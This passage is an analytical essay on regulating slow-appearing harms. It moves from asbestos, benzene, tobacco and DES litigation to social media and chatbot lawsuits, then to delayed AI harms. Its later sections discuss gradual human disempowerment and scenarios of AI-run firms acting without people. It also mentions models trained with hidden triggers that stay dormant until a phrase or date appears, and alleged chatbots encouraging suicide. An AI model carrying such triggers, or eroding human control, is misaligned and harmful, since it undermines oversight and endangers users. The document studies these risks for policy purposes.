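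The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, again by five votes to four, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that the agency first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers at "significant risk". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. By that measure, the risk from DES, which gave cancer to about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, would just have counted as significant.

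Stevens allowed the agency to extrapolate from higher doses rather than show that workers had died at the old limit. It could also err on the side of protecting workers as long as reputable science supported its assumptions. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that the agency had found the data too poor for such a calculation, so workers would bear the risk of the scientific uncertainty.

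The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration was able to calculate the risk from benzene, but it took years. In 1987 it estimated that 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 parts per million throughout a working life would die of leukaemia because of it, compared with 10 at 1 part per million. It then set the limit at 1 part per million, the same limit the Supreme Court had struck down in 1980. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how many workers were exposed and how heavily.

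The 1987 estimate relied on studies of workers in rubber factories, some of whom had started in the 1940s. A regulator assessing a new substance has no such workers to study and must estimate the risk from animal tests or theory.

### Two asbestos bans before the same court

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed this if a chemical presented an "unreasonable risk", but required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

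The judges accepted that asbestos kills, but objected that the agency had banned it without properly comparing milder measures, such as labels or exposure limits, and without showing that substitutes were safer. They also examined the costs product by product. The agency estimated that the whole rule would save 148 to 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. The ban on asbestos pipe would save three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The judges remarked that more Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks over the same thirteen years than the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

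The EPA had discounted future benefits over the years until a worker would have breathed the dust, but the judges said it should have discounted them over the years until the worker would have fallen ill. At 3% a year, a death forty years after exposure then counts for 31% as much as it did under the EPA's method. The judges' method is standard accounting, but it weakens the case for banning substances that cause harm slowly.

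The EPA completed no other ban on an existing chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act for 28 years. In 2016, Congress removed the law's "least burdensome" requirement and told the agency to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The agency now considers cost only when choosing how to restrict the chemical.

In March 2024 the EPA used the amended Toxic Substances Control Act to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, including brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms in chlorine plants. The deadlines ranged from months to years. Chemical industry associations said the ban went too far, while the steelworkers' union, firefighters and public health groups said it did not go far enough. The legal challenges all ended up in the Fifth Circuit.

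Borst (2026), in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, reports that nearly all the judges' questions at the hearing on 1 June 2026 concerned standing, the requirement that whoever sues must show an injury of their own. On 19 November the court dismissed every challenge to the ban on that ground, so the ban stands. Engelhardt's opinion for all three judges, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), does not address whether the EPA had enough evidence.

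The two sides failed to show standing for different reasons. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the industry associations had given the question a single sentence and had not shown which companies were their members, which they could have fixed with an affidavit filed on time. The firefighters did file evidence on time, including government figures showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the general rate, but the court called their claim of increased risk vague conjecture. A firefighter who will fall ill in 2056 cannot yet show an injury, while a company can already show what a ban costs it.

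Courts can still strike down rules made under the new statute. On 15 September 2026 another panel of the Fifth Circuit vacated one of them, the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride, which had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The asbestos ban may therefore have survived only because nobody with a recognised injury challenged it.

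### A minority of scientists can be enough

World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict imports to protect health, but other countries can challenge the restriction as disguised protectionism. Canada, then a large exporter of asbestos, challenged France's 1997 ban and argued that people could use chrysotile safely if they controlled the dust. In 2001 the organization's Appellate Body upheld the ban, ruling that a government need not quantify the risk and may rely in good faith on a "divergent" scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources, even if most scientists disagree.

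The Appellate Body had already said in 1998 that a government may rely on a minority scientific view, in a dispute over Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe still lost that case. One expert had estimated that hormone residues might give breast cancer to one woman in a million. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because it did not come from studies of the residues in meat, so a government relying on a minority view needs one based on research into the specific hazard.

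This test is easier to meet than the one for benzene. In 1980, most cancer specialists agreed with OSHA that benzene was hazardous, but the agency lost because it had not quantified the risk.

### Why lawsuits deter poorly when harm is late

Victims who sue do not need to wait for an agency. On Shavell's analysis, however, the threat of a lawsuit deters poorly when victims are unlikely to sue, as with diffuse harm, or when the company could not pay. These shortfalls multiply:

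expected payment today = harm × share for which victims sue × share the company can pay × discount factor

Suppose a product will cause £20 million of harm in thirty years, half of the victims sue, and the company can pay 40% of what it owes. At a 5% discount rate, the expected payment is worth 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.231, or about £0.9 million, today. A company that could save £1 million by leaving out a safeguard would gain by doing so, even though the safeguard would have prevented £20 million of harm.

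If the time limit for suing runs from the injury, it can expire before the victim knows about the injury. In *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), the House of Lords held that steelworkers with dust disease had sued too late, because dust had damaged their lungs years before any doctor could have detected the damage. Parliament changed the law the same year. Until 1986, New York's time limit ran from exposure, which shut out many women whose mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant with them. The state then gave these women a year to bring their old claims.

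Most American states now use a discovery rule, under which the time limit for suing starts when the victim learns, or should have learned, of the illness and its cause. Companies dislike the rule because they may have to defend decisions that nobody still alive remembers, so some legislatures add a final deadline counted from the date of sale. In the European Union the final deadline for claims over defective products has been ten years. A directive adopted in 2024 extends it to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, which would still be too short for most people with mesothelioma. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

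Latency also makes it hard to identify the company responsible. Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken DES, could not tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that she could sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it had not made her mother's pills.

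If 1,000 daughters sue, a company with 30% of the market probably injured about 300 of them. Under market-share liability it pays 30% of the damages in all 1,000 cases, which comes to about as much as paying those 300 in full. The payment in each case is wrong, but the total is roughly right, and companies consider the total when deciding how careful to be. The dissenting judges objected that defendants would pay for injuries they had not caused, and several other states have refused to follow California. Courts have also mostly declined to extend the idea to asbestos, because asbestos products differ in how much dust they release.

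British judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma patients who had worked for several careless employers. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) the House of Lords required patients to show only that an employer had materially increased the risk. Since 2006 any one such employer has been liable for the full damages.

### Relative risk above two

A patient must also show that the product caused the disease. Write RR for the relative risk. For every RR cases among exposed people, one would have happened anyway, so the probability that the exposure caused a particular case is

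(RR − 1) ÷ RR

Plaintiffs in civil courts must show that an exposure more likely than not caused their harm. Among exposed people, the exposure accounts for more than half of cases when the relative risk is above 2. A federal appeals court applied this rule to the morning sickness drug Bendectin in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995). The families lost because they could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. That was very probably the right result, since later studies found no link between the drug and birth defects.

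When a hazard is real, the rule can give wrong results in both directions. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the link is causal and 1,000 exposed patients sue.

| Relative risk | Example | Cases due to the exposure | Patients paid under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bladder cancer, as critics of saccharin predicted | 38 | 0 |
| 1.9 | Invented | 474 | 0 |
| 2.1 | IQ below 70 after a five-point loss | 524 | 1,000 |
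| 14 | Lung cancer in smokers, London study | 929 | 1,000 |

Where courts require a relative risk above 2 to prove causation, a company whose product has a relative risk of 1.9 pays nothing, even though the product caused about 474 of every 1,000 cases among exposed people. At a relative risk of 2.1, it pays for all 1,000 cases, nearly twice what it owes. Firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the general rate, which is exactly at the threshold, and most diffuse harm falls below it.

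Another option is to pay in proportion to the probability that the exposure caused the disease. Britain's compensation scheme for nuclear workers with cancer starts paying at a probability of 20%, with a quarter of the full sum, and pays in full at 50%. The scheme works because employers recorded each worker's radiation dose, but few other exposures are recorded this way.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have criticised the formula that converts relative risk into a probability of causation. Suppose an exposure brings a disease forward from age 70 to 60 in people who would have had it anyway. The number of people who ever get the disease does not change, so the lifetime relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero. Because every patient has still lost ten healthy years, the result is better read as a minimum.

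### What the asbestos and tobacco suits achieved

In 1973 the Fifth Circuit ruled in favour of Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas and Louisiana for more than thirty years. The ruling opened the way for other asbestos claims. By 2002 about 730,000 Americans had claimed for asbestos injuries, and companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on the claims, according to the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Claimants received about 42% of that after lawyers' fees and other costs.

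Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and more than 100 companies have followed. The trust that took over Manville's debts began paying claims in full in 1988 and soon ran short of money. From 2001 it paid 5% of each claim's value, so people who fell ill later received far less than the first claimants did for the same disease.

Lawsuits probably did more than the EPA to end the use of asbestos in the United States. Consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 35,000 in 1991, when the court threw out the EPA's ban. Public fear and limits on workplace dust also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the decline was due to the courts. The decline came too late to help people who were dying from earlier exposure.

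Between 1954 and 1994, smokers brought about 800 claims against tobacco companies. The companies lost only two at trial and won both on appeal. Smokers lost because juries thought they had chosen to smoke and because the companies outspent every plaintiff, not because the relative risk was too low.

In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating its poorer patients. A state does not have to prove what made any one patient ill, because it can add up thousands of bills and use population figures to estimate smoking's share. Other states followed, and in November 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and publish their files. They raised prices to cover the cost, so smokers paid much of it, though higher prices also led people to smoke less. The settlement came 48 years after the London and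 American studies.

The internal company documents that came to light may have mattered as much as the money. The memoranda that Judge Kessler relied on in 2006 had become public largely through earlier lawsuits and a leak by a law firm's clerk. Asbestos plaintiffs found a 1935 letter in which the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". No regulator had obtained these documents, because none had the power to demand them or a strong reason to look for them.

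### Social media: one verdict and many settlements

Thousands of American families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over addiction, depression and other harm to children. Nearly all the cases challenge design features, such as endless scrolling and notifications, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs must therefore also show that the design caused the harm, rather than what other people posted or anything else in the child's life.

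Judges have selected a few "bellwether" cases to try first, as a guide to what the rest are worth. The first to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that her troubles had other causes, including a difficult childhood. A California jury only has to find that a product was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it doubled the risk. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable, and they were ordered to pay $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta has appealed.

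No other individual case had reached a verdict by early November. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, describes a July case that ended when three companies settled and the plaintiff dropped her claim against Meta. Two teenagers' joint trial in the autumn ended when all four companies settled on confidential terms. The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a particular user, but that they do not trust juries to follow the argument.

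The states again avoided the question of individual causation by accusing Meta of deceiving the public about its designs and collecting young children's data without parental consent. In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in California, Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion and to cap the time teenagers can spend on its apps. The maximum payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

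The agreement came much sooner after the alleged harm than the tobacco settlement did, partly because this harm appears within years of first use. The agreement does not establish how much depression the platforms cause, and a trial might not have done so either.

### Chatbots: no finding of liability yet

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the app was a defective product and had caused his death. The company argued that the app was not legally a product and that its output was protected speech.

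In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed, and she declined at that stage to rule that its output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of the court records up to 25 October, Moen (2026) found no case in which a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

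Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It took four years to reach that point, compared with decades for asbestos companies. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, so unless a higher bid arrives, the sale will bring in less than 40 cents for each dollar owed. Garcia's claim had settled before the bankruptcy, but anyone whose injury appears in 2035 will face the insolvent defendant Shavell described.

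OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces many more suits. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight other states on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company falsely claimed its products were safe. Their examples range from encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice to weakening users' critical thinking. A state can win a deception claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

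Private plaintiffs have to prove causation. One woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Chat records make these cases easier than most because they show what the user and the chatbot wrote and when, which is far better evidence of exposure than a mother's memory of a pill she took. But they can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. Suicide nearly always has several causes, so much will depend on whether courts require proof that the chatbot was a substantial factor, as California does, or something closer to proof that it doubled the risk.

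### The case for relying on courts

Producers usually know more about their products than officials do, which on Shavell's analysis favours liability over detailed rules. Liability also leaves useful products on sale while making producers weigh the harm, and it does not depend on an agency's budget or on election results. Asbestos supports the argument, since lawsuits helped to cut American use by about 95% before the court threw out the ban. Social media does too, since the states obtained limits on teenagers' use that Congress had not imposed.

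The main reply is that courts act too late, because they hear from people who are already ill, and by then the committed harm has built up. The prospect of paying damages could still make companies careful from the start, but the example of the £1 million safeguard shows that discounting, insolvency and victims who never sue leave little of that incentive. For example, an American who lost three IQ points to leaded petrol in 1968 never had a realistic claim against anyone.

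Courts and regulators also rely on each other's evidence. The tobacco plaintiffs used government reports, and regulators later used the plaintiffs' documents. Confidential settlements interrupt this exchange and leave the remaining plaintiffs and regulators with less evidence. Sarah Gardner, a campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, told Bansal that the company settled its November trial to keep thousands of internal documents from the public, though she is guessing at its motive. The 1998 tobacco agreement required the companies to publish their files, and states suing AI companies could ask for the same.

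## Which AI harms are delayed, diffuse or hard to attribute

Families who sue chatbot companies can name the product, the dates and the injury, but nobody can yet name all three for many of the other harms that people expect from AI. A fraud usually comes to light within days, while a loss of skill may take years to appear. A slight shift in public opinion may affect everyone without injuring anyone in particular.

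Four questions help sort these harms: how long after exposure the harm appears, whether it is spread too thinly for any single case to stand out, whether anyone can show which product or company caused it, and whether it would stop if everyone stopped using the product today. The last question matters most to a regulator deciding whether to wait, because committed harm, which would continue even if use stopped, can build up in the meantime. The answers in the table are judgements about how each harm would work, since researchers have measured few of them.

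| Harm | Delay | Diffuse? | Hard to attribute? | Does stopping the exposure stop the harm? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Months to years | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Adults can usually relearn a skill, but they first have to notice that they have lost it. |
| Emotional dependence | Weeks to years | Partly | Yes | Partly | Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so it is hard to tell which came first. |
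| Effects on children's development | Years | Yes | Yes | Probably not | A child who misses a stage of learning may not catch up, and most classmates use the same tools. |
| Narrowing of opinion | Years | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Each person's views shift slightly, and news, friends and politics shift them too. |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | About ten years for the full effect | Partly | Yes | No | The shortage of experienced staff appears only when the missing trainees would have become senior. |
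| Gradual loss of human control over institutions | Decades | Yes | Yes | Only while people can still stop it | Many small decisions to delegate add up, and no single one looks harmful. |
| Hidden flaws in models | Until a trigger occurs | No | Partly | Yes, before the trigger | A model that nobody runs can do nothing. |
| Weaknesses in AI-written code | Months to years | No | Partly | No | The code stays in use after the programmer stops using AI. |
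| Encrypted data recorded today | Possibly decades | No | Yes | No | Nobody can call back a copy that a spy has already stored. |
| Fraud | Days | No | Partly | Yes | The victim sees that the money has gone. |
| Intrusions into computer systems | Days to months | No | Partly | Mostly | Investigators can usually trace what the attacker did. |
| Faked images | Hours to days | No | Partly | Not entirely | The victim recognises the fake at once, but copies keep circulating. |

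Some AI harms, such as loss of skill, dependence and gradual loss of control, accumulate with use, as lung damage does with smoking. Others come from dormant faults, such as a weakness in code, that do nothing until some condition occurs. Cumulative harms should appear first in the earliest and heaviest users, just as Merewether found asbestosis mainly in workers with long service. Heavy users fare no worse than others before a dormant fault takes effect, so someone has to inspect the system itself to find it.

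### Harms that build with use

Someone who has a program write every letter gets less practice and slowly becomes worse at writing. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could similarly weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. An adult who stops relying on a machine can practise an old skill again, but a child who never learned to build an argument has no such skill to return to.

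Emotional harms from AI can be immediate or slow. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) points out that one bad reply can immediately harm a person in crisis, and ordinary safety tests check for such replies. Dependence builds over many conversations in which no single reply is wrong, so a test that checks replies one at a time will miss it. People around the user can also be harmed by a product they never used, as women were when they washed their husbands' asbestos-covered clothes. For example, someone used to an AI companion that never argues may find friends tiring, and those friends lose something too.

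Ifländer and colleagues also expect long use to change what people feel and notice, making it hard for them to tell what they have stopped caring about. They therefore count an effect as harm even if the person doesn't recognise it. That makes sense for a harm that dulls awareness, but it makes the claim hard to test. A teenager who feels differently after two years with a chatbot may just have grown up, and only a comparison with similar teenagers who didn't use one could show whether the chatbot caused the change.

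A narrowing of opinion would be even harder to see. If chatbots moved one voter in a hundred from one side of an evenly divided question to the other, that could decide a referendum, yet researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. They would also need a group that does not use chatbots. Researchers studying lead had similar trouble finding unexposed children when nearly every child lived near traffic.

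Entry-level jobs show how committed harm can build up without physical injury. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 trainees a year, each of whom becomes senior after ten years and retires thirty years after that, so it has 30,000 senior members. If employers use AI for the trainees' work and hire only half as many, the number of senior members does not change for ten years. If employers then notice the problem and return to hiring 1,000 a year, the shortage still grows by 500 a year for ten more years, to 5,000, and lasts until the missing people would have retired.

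The shortage will not matter if AI can do the senior work as well by then, although some people will still have missed out on a first job. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so the skill can start to disappear before machines are good enough to replace it.

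### Gradual loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need people. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

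If AI did people's work more cheaply, governments and firms would have less reason to keep people educated, healthy and content. Competition would push them to hand over the work anyway, since any that refused would lose to rivals. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

They also argue that people's loss of influence in one area weakens their defences in others. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, growth could speed up, crime could fall and public services could improve, so the usual measures of success would be poor surrogates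 for how much influence people still had.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe a hypothetical case in which AI gradually harms people and nobody is clearly to blame. Managers buy software that gives good business advice and gradually let it do their jobs. Automated companies trade faster with one another than with companies run by people, until a group of them can operate without human involvement and then uses up resources that people need. Critch and Russell compare this sort of change to small amounts of lead in food, which nobody notices in any one meal.

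Harm can also come from many programs interacting. In 2010, for example, trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage. A gradual loss of control would be harder to investigate because it has no single agent or defining event, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

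*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived. In the paper's scenario for 2040, faked media have destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become tools for attackers. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war. An inquiry into such a disaster would probably blame the cyberattack, although the earlier damage had made it fatal.

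Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed, but the world also recovered from COVID-19, so the example supports the objection too. The second is that the theory is too complex to predict anything. She replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor early signs of instability. Monitoring helps only if someone knows what level of instability is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves that for later research.

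Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse and overlook serious opposition, such as strikes, new political parties and bans, that could slow or reverse the process. This is a fair criticism, and opposition did eventually change the law on asbestos and tobacco. But it came decades late in both cases, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the means of resistance, for instance by letting governments predict and prevent protests.

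The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues instead that the convincing versions of the theory need either AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or a few people who use AI to concentrate power. It calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated". People without wages could still own shares in AI companies or vote to tax them. But people who live on dividends or state payments rely entirely on the law to protect that income, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

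In a comment on Kulveit (2025), the forum post that announced *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asks whether it would be bad for people to lose power peacefully. He compares this to the aristocracy's loss of influence during the industrial revolution, which few people regret. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same decline as a warning that owning property does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. Barnett's comparison is reassuring only if people would keep what the aristocrats kept, including the protection of the law.

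Delegating to AI does not by itself disempower people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems, as airline passengers reach their destination without flying the plane. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it.

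The oil states support one step of the argument, though Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Nobody has observed the whole chain of events that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and its probability is very uncertain. It is still the clearest case in which waiting for proof could fail, because the harm is the loss of the power to respond.

### Dormant faults

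A dormant fault causes no gradual damage that could serve as a warning. Researchers have deliberately trained models to behave well until a certain phrase or date appears in the text, so such a hidden flaw is at least possible. These flaws become more serious when people let a system act directly. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent that pays bills may send the money before anyone checks. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) expected delayed and system-wide harms to increase as developers built systems that plan further ahead and act without human intervention.

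A flaw in human-written software can go unnoticed for years. Log4j, a free program that a huge number of other products use to keep records, had a serious flaw from 2013 that security researchers reported only in late 2021. Attackers were using it around the world within days. If programmers everywhere rely on the same few AI models, a mistake that one model makes repeatedly could end up in thousands of programs, and an attacker who found it could use it against all of them. Few programmers record which lines an AI wrote, so investigators might struggle to trace the mistake back to the model.

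A long period without trouble is weak evidence that a system has no latent flaw. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a system contains a flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, has a 5% chance of taking effect each year. After ten years without trouble, the inspector should still put the chance of a flaw at about 37%. Emery Hayhurst relied on this sort of evidence when he defended leaded petrol in 1925.

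Weak code is much easier to repair than asbestos exposure, at least if someone finds the fault in time. A programmer can prevent harm by correcting the code before anyone exploits it, but nobody can remove asbestos fibres once a worker has breathed them in.

### Recording now, decrypting later

Nobody can undo the leak of a message. Most online communication relies on encryption that no ordinary computer can break in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster, could break the most common kinds. A spy agency can therefore record encrypted messages today and read them once it has such a machine.

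Codebreakers have read stored messages years after they were sent. In the 1940s the United States collected thousands of coded Soviet telegrams, some of them vulnerable because Soviet clerks had used the same code pages twice. American analysts worked on them for decades. In 1949 a telegram from 1944 led them to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. By then the Soviet Union could no longer protect the message.

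The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. Let S be the number of years that information must stay secret, M the number of years it will take to switch to new encryption, and Q the number of years until someone can break the old kind. Some secrets will leak if

S + M > Q

A US executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish switching, which makes M about nine years. If some files must stay secret for 25 years, the government is safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2060. Finishing in 2030 would move that date to 2055. Switching earlier protects messages not yet sent, but not those a spy has already recorded.

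The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in 2023 that information with long-term secrecy requirements was especially at risk. The agency also estimates that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

AI may bring this danger sooner by finding new ways to break codes, though it did not create it. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch at once and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data.

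Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that agencies in Britain and Australia and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. Security experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

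The security of the replacement encryption is also uncertain. Much of it relies on lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Days before the official warning, Anthropic published an attack that one of its AI models had found on some lattice problems. The attack would need a quantum computer to run. The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some types of lattice. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the new American standards and advised continuing the switch.

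The lattice result resembles the replacement of bisphenol A with a closely related, less-studied chemical. Cryptographers can reduce the risk by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker must break both. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change methods quickly matters more than trusting any one of them.

Governments are acting before anyone has shown that a spy has read a stored message. Waiting for such proof would be especially unwise because spies who succeed keep it secret. Britain, for example, did not reveal until the 1970s that it had read German military codes in the Second World War.

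### Harms that show at once

In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters faked colleagues' faces and voices. The worker discovered the fraud by checking with head office. Computer intrusions take a little longer to find, with a median of 11 days before detection in 2024, according to the security company Mandiant.

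Harm-triggered rules can work for such cases because victims complain and investigators know where to start. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 after celebrities and school pupils found fake nude images of themselves online. The act makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

This approach works only if the first cases are bearable. A bank can learn from one large fraud, but the first successful attack on several countries' power grids could kill many people before any government wrote a rule. The same technology can also do slow damage. Kasirzadeh expects convincing fakes to weaken people's trust in private messages as well as public news, and people won't file complaints about that loss of trust.

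### How far the comparison holds

Companies replace AI models much faster than factories replaced their machinery. OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and replaced it as the default model in August 2025. If researchers had started a study on the day of its release, spent six months recruiting people, followed them for a year and taken six more months to publish, their results would have appeared nine months after the replacement.

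The company could then have replied that the new model was different. This is the latency lacuna again, in months instead of decades.

The gap matters more for some harms than others. A tendency to flatter users may disappear with the next version, so a late study of it has little use. Skill loss from lack of practice depends on how much work people hand over, so evidence about one model probably applies to the next. If anything, people will hand over more to a better model.

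Exposure to AI also varies in kind much more than exposure to asbestos fibres does. Asking a chatbot to explain a proof may have the opposite effect on a student from asking it to do the homework. Companies and users also change their behaviour in response to rules. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that restricting one use often moves the harm somewhere less visible, and that some early choices become very hard to undo.

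AI's benefits weaken the comparison further, although asbestos was useful too and saved lives in fires. A chatbot may help a patient understand a diagnosis or teach a pupil who has no tutor. A ban would end these benefits, which is a strong argument against it but a weaker one against cheap measures such as keeping records.

Many effects on adults may be reversible, which would reduce committed harm and make delaying regulation less harmful. Reversal is less likely for children, people who never got a first job, and governments that no longer know how to work without the software.

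The most helpful difference between AI and earlier slow-acting hazards is that exposure is easier to measure. AI companies can record when each person used a product, for how long and what it replied, whereas the Rochdale asbestos factory lacked reliable early dust records. With consent, researchers could link these logs to school results or health records and measure doses more precisely than Doll and Hill could in their studies of smoking. But the companies hold the logs and may delete them for good privacy reasons. The logs also don't record what happened to users afterwards.

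In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have time to adapt to AI. They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people use it for. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and habits in hospitals, banks and governments to slow AI similarly. They therefore prefer policies that help society cope with many possible problems over restrictions aimed at uncertain disasters.

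Their argument is strongest for large institutions, and is a good reason to doubt the faster versions of gradual disempowerment. It is weaker for a teenager with a phone, who can start using a chatbot without anyone's approval. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. At most about one in eight of the 2025 users could have been using it for two years, so a harm that takes two years to appear would have been almost invisible.

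Slow adoption gives people time to adapt only if the harm appears faster than the technology spreads, which did not happen with asbestos. If use doubles every ten years and a harm takes ten years to appear, half of the eventual harm from use to date is visible at any time. With the same delay, only about 3% is visible if use doubles every two years.

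## Studies of people who use AI

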